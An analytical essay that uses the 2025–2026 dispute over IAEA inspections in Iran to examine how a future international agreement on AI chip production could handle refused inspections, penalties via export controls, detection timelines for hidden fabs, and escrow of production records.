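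On 12 June the board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and agreed to an immediate visit. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The agency cancelled the visit, and by the end of the month it had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety. IAEA (2025) records that Iran agreed to this halt in inspections. Iran began refusing access only later, and on 2 July its president signed a law suspending cooperation.

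The IAEA's last estimate, given in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), is that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent on 13 June 2025. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. The stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or a little over ten significant quantities.

Iran would need few centrifuges to enrich its 60 per cent uranium to 90 per cent. Producing one significant quantity this way takes about 60 separative work units if the waste still contains 20 per cent uranium-235, compared with about 5,400 when starting from natural uranium. In theory, 100 IR-6 machines could do those 60 units of work in five or six weeks, in a much smaller hall than Fordow's.

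The agency's target is to verify this kind of material every month. By November 2026 nobody had checked it for 17 months.

### Partial access, then another war

In September 2025 Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections, including at the bombed sites. The old UN sanctions returned on 28 September under the nuclear deal's veto-proof procedure, and Iran declared their return void. On 20 November the agency's board passed another resolution against Iran, and Iran ended the Cairo agreement the same day.

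Iran had meanwhile let inspectors into sites that had not been bombed. They made ten visits in October and November 2025, and by late February 2026 they had been to every undamaged declared plant at least once, except an unfinished power station. They had not entered any of the eight damaged ones. They also did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was, although Iran said that it too had been attacked.

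Satellite pictures showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium. The agency asked to see the tunnels on 6 February 2026, and Iran refused the same day.

On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. Press accounts differ on whether they hit nuclear sites. Some mention only the 2025 strikes, while AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) reported new strikes on nuclear facilities. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) largely settles the question. In March the agency saw from satellite images that the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz were damaged, as was a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor, and that a heavy-water plant was severely damaged. It does not class the heavy-water plant as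 a nuclear facility, which may explain some of the disagreement. It could not tell from the images what had happened underground.

On 17 June Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum under which Iran would dilute its enriched uranium on site while the agency watched, as part of a final agreement. Trump declared the memorandum dead on 8 July, according to *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), the Iranian news site Tabnak's condensed version of the agency's November report.

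### The referral

On 9 September 2026 the board voted by 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The IAEA's statute requires the board to report any non-compliance it finds, but the board had put this off three times, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States said the delay was meant to give Iran more chances to comply.

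The referral was based on a finding that Iran had failed to explain the old uranium traces. The dispute over the bombed plants came later, but the board's resolution covers both, as The Straits Times reported in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

The board had also found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. The Council demanded a halt to enrichment that July and imposed sanctions in December, according to *IAEA Referral to UNSC Revives a Two-Decade Dispute as War Complicates Diplomacy* (2026), from the Iranian-American advocacy group NIAC. Russia and China supported those sanctions. In 2026 they joined Iran in a statement that the new referral "lacks a legal basis", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), and either of them could veto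 new sanctions.

At the board's next meeting, on 18 November, Grossi proposed that inspectors return through "gradual, technical steps". The agency's reports list more than a dozen visits to Iran since the 2025 strikes, though all those since the second war began have been to Bushehr. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) therefore cannot be right in reporting that agency staff had visited only once since the strikes.

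### Could inspections guide an attack?

Iran told the agency in February 2026 that continuing threats made normal inspections impossible and that allowing them would be "inconsistent with Iran's essential security considerations". In November, Iran, Russia and China told the board that inspections could fully resume only after the attacks and threats had ended and Iran had credible assurances that they would not recur, according to *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’* (2026) from Al-Manar, a Lebanese channel run by Hezbollah.

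Iranian officials rarely spell out the military reasons for refusing access, but they are fairly easy to infer. An inspector who entered the Isfahan tunnels would learn how much uranium had survived and which entrances still worked. The agency would report at least some of this to its board, which includes the United States and often publishes such reports within a week or so. An attacker could use the information to decide what to hit again. Even giving the agency the new plant's address would create the same risk.

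The timing of the two attacks made the suspicion worse. Israel struck the day after the board's finding in 2025. The second war began in 2026, the day after the agency sent its members a confidential report that highlighted Isfahan. Cyprus Mail's *IAEA report says Iran must allow inspections, points at Isfahan* (2026) noted before the war that Washington could use the report to support its case. The timing does not show that the agency's work caused either attack. Trump had already massed forces in the region, and the traffic at Isfahan was visible in pictures that anybody could buy.

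The Western governments replied that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. In a statement published as the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), they added that, according to the agency, no technical or safety reason now prevented visits to the damaged plants. Grossi had told Iran in February that it could not make cooperation conditional on the removal of threats, though he also said repeatedly that nobody should attack nuclear plants.

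This reply is stronger on law than on security, because the United States was both one of the four governments that made the statement and one of the two that had bombed the sites. Still, Iran's argument explains only part of its conduct. It does not explain why Iran failed to account for the particles at Turquzabad for six years before the first strike, or why it refused to discuss the new plant's design anywhere, when the agency had offered to do so at an office in Tehran.

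### What a refusal proves

Inspectors can end up with three different results, and politicians often run them together.

| Result | What inspectors have established | Iran in November 2026 | Chip example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion proven | Somebody has taken declared material for a forbidden or unknown use | Nobody has shown this for the 440.9 kg | An unregistered accelerator contains a die that a certified fab reported as scrap |
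| Diversion not excluded | They cannot account for the material | The agency's position on the whole enriched stock | A fab has lost its yield records, so inspectors cannot rule out 300,000 extra dies |
| Access denied | They made a valid request and the state kept them out | The Isfahan plant and the other bombed sites | A fab keeps inspectors at the gate past the deadline |

The board based its 2025 finding on different grounds, Iran's failure to cooperate over material it had never declared. A state can be in breach without diverting any declared material, and denying access can itself be a breach even if the building is empty.

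How suspicious a refusal should make inspectors depends on how often an honest government would refuse too. Suppose that inspectors think there is a 10 per cent chance that a country is hiding something, and that a government with something to hide turns them away 90 per cent of the time. If honest governments refuse only 5 per cent of the time, a refusal raises the chance of concealment to 67 per cent:

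(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05)

If honest governments refuse access 60 per cent of the time because they fear an attack, a refusal raises the chance of a hidden weapons effort to only 14 per cent. Iran's refusal is therefore weaker evidence of one than it would have been in peacetime, though the missing uranium is just as dangerous.

Fab owners rarely fear being bombed, but they have an honest reason to refuse access because they want to protect their own and their customers' designs. A chip agreement with good managed access and neutral inspectors would remove most of that reason, so a company or government that still refused would look much more suspicious. Without those arrangements, every refusal would have an innocent explanation.

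### Who would judge a refusal at a fab

IAEA inspectors report the facts, the agency's board decides whether they amount to non-compliance, and the UN Security Council decides on penalties. Each stage can hold up the next. Iran's referral to the Security Council came 15 months after the 2025 finding of non-compliance, and the United States or China could veto any penalty against itself.

Judging access could be much simpler. Records would show whether inspectors were inside a fab within two hours of asking, so no government would need to vote on it. Chip negotiators could let the inspectorate's head certify a refusal, with penalties starting after a fixed period unless a majority of members voted to stop them. The UN sanctions on Iran returned under a similar rule. But Iran, Russia and China do not recognise those sanctions, and they have little effect on Iran's oil trade if China ignores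 them.

Penalties on chip production would depend less on universal support, because a few companies in friendly countries control most of the supplies.

| Penalty | Who could impose it | Effect on a fab that already has its machines |
|---|---|---|
| No new lithography machines | The Netherlands and Japan | None at first, though it could not expand easily |
| No servicing or spare parts | The same two, and the United States | Yields fall within 12 to 18 months |
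| No high-bandwidth memory | South Korea and the United States | Accelerator assembly stops when the stockpile runs out |

But a government can only withhold what it still supplies. ASML has never sold China an EUV machine, and the United States has restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China since December 2024. If Washington also bans servicing, it will have almost nothing left to threaten to withhold when inspectors are turned away. The United States had a similar problem with Iran after 2018, because it had already restored its sanctions while Iran was still keeping to the deal.

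Penalties against the United States would be harder still to impose. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea depend on American protection and would be unlikely to cut off American fabs. China could withhold materials such as gallium, as it did in December 2024, but its own exporters would lose sales. An agreement could require both sides to deposit something they would forfeit for a violation, such as money or a stock of accelerators in a neutral country, although no government has proposed this.

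### How much time detection buys

A hidden fab takes years to build, so inspectors have a long period in which finding it would be useful, but that period ends abruptly. Suppose a government spends two years building the fab and a third year getting the process to work, then makes 100,000 accelerators a year. When somebody finds the fab, foreign suppliers stop all servicing, and output falls steadily to zero over 18 months.

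| Discovery | Accelerators already made | Made during the decline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of year 1, during construction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| End of year 3, as production starts | 0 | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| End of year 4 | 100,000 | 75,000 | 175,000 |
| End of year 5 | 200,000 | 75,000 | 275,000 |

The first row assumes the government gives up, since it cannot finish the fab without more machines. The later rows are optimistic, because local engineers could keep some machines running for much longer than 18 months. Cutting memory supplies might work faster, unless the owner has stockpiled memory.

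Even the first chips would matter under a strict limit on computing. The first 1,000 accelerators would be less than four days' output. At 10^15 useful operations a second each, they would take about 12 days to exceed the limit of 10^24 operations proposed by Scher and colleagues. The full 100,000 would take less than three hours. A response that took months, as the board's did, would come after the limit had been exceeded.

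Closing the fab would not remove the chips it had already made. If 5 per cent of them broke down each year, 77 per cent would still work after five years. Iran's enriched uranium poses a longer-lasting version of this problem, because it does not wear out or become obsolete. The strikes wrecked Iran's known enrichment plants, and Iranian officials say that the country has stopped enriching, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. But the agency believes that more than 200 kg of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent is still at one site.

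Chips at least need somewhere to run, so inspectors who find a fab should immediately look for the data centres it supplied. The owner might disperse the chips within weeks.

### What depends on Iran's circumstances

The bombing makes Iran a poor guide to how often states will refuse inspectors in peacetime. An attack on a Chinese or American fab would risk a war between nuclear powers, so neither government is likely to try it. Taiwan's fabs, however, could become targets in a war with China. Taiwanese officials would worry about an international inspectorate holding a detailed map of TSMC's sites, for the same reason that Iran gives.

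India and Pakistan have dealt with this fear by agreeing, in 1988, not to attack each other's nuclear installations. They have exchanged lists of those installations every January since 1992, even during several military crises. The agreement protects only listed installations, so each side has a reason to declare what it has. A chip agreement could protect declared fabs in the same way. In September 2026 Iran asked the IAEA's members to consider a ban on attacks against inspected nuclear plants, but the members had not adopted one by the time of the referral.

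The uranium stock was also unique to Iran, the only state without nuclear weapons under the NPT to have enriched uranium to 60 per cent. Iran could build that stock openly, under inspection, because the NPT sets no limit on enrichment. A chip agreement that let countries accumulate powerful accelerators in registered data centres would run a similar risk, because a government that expelled the inspectors would keep the chips and need no secret fab.

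Iran could withhold the camera recordings because they never left the country, so the same loss could occur in a country at peace or with different politics. A fab that gave inspectors only a daily code for each production record could also withhold its records, since the codes would expose a changed record but could not replace a missing one. Inspectors should therefore hold encrypted copies abroad, with the key split between the fab's government and a neutral body so that neither could read them alone. A government could still stop sending new data, but inspectors would know the day it stopped, and a key-sharing rule could then release the older records.
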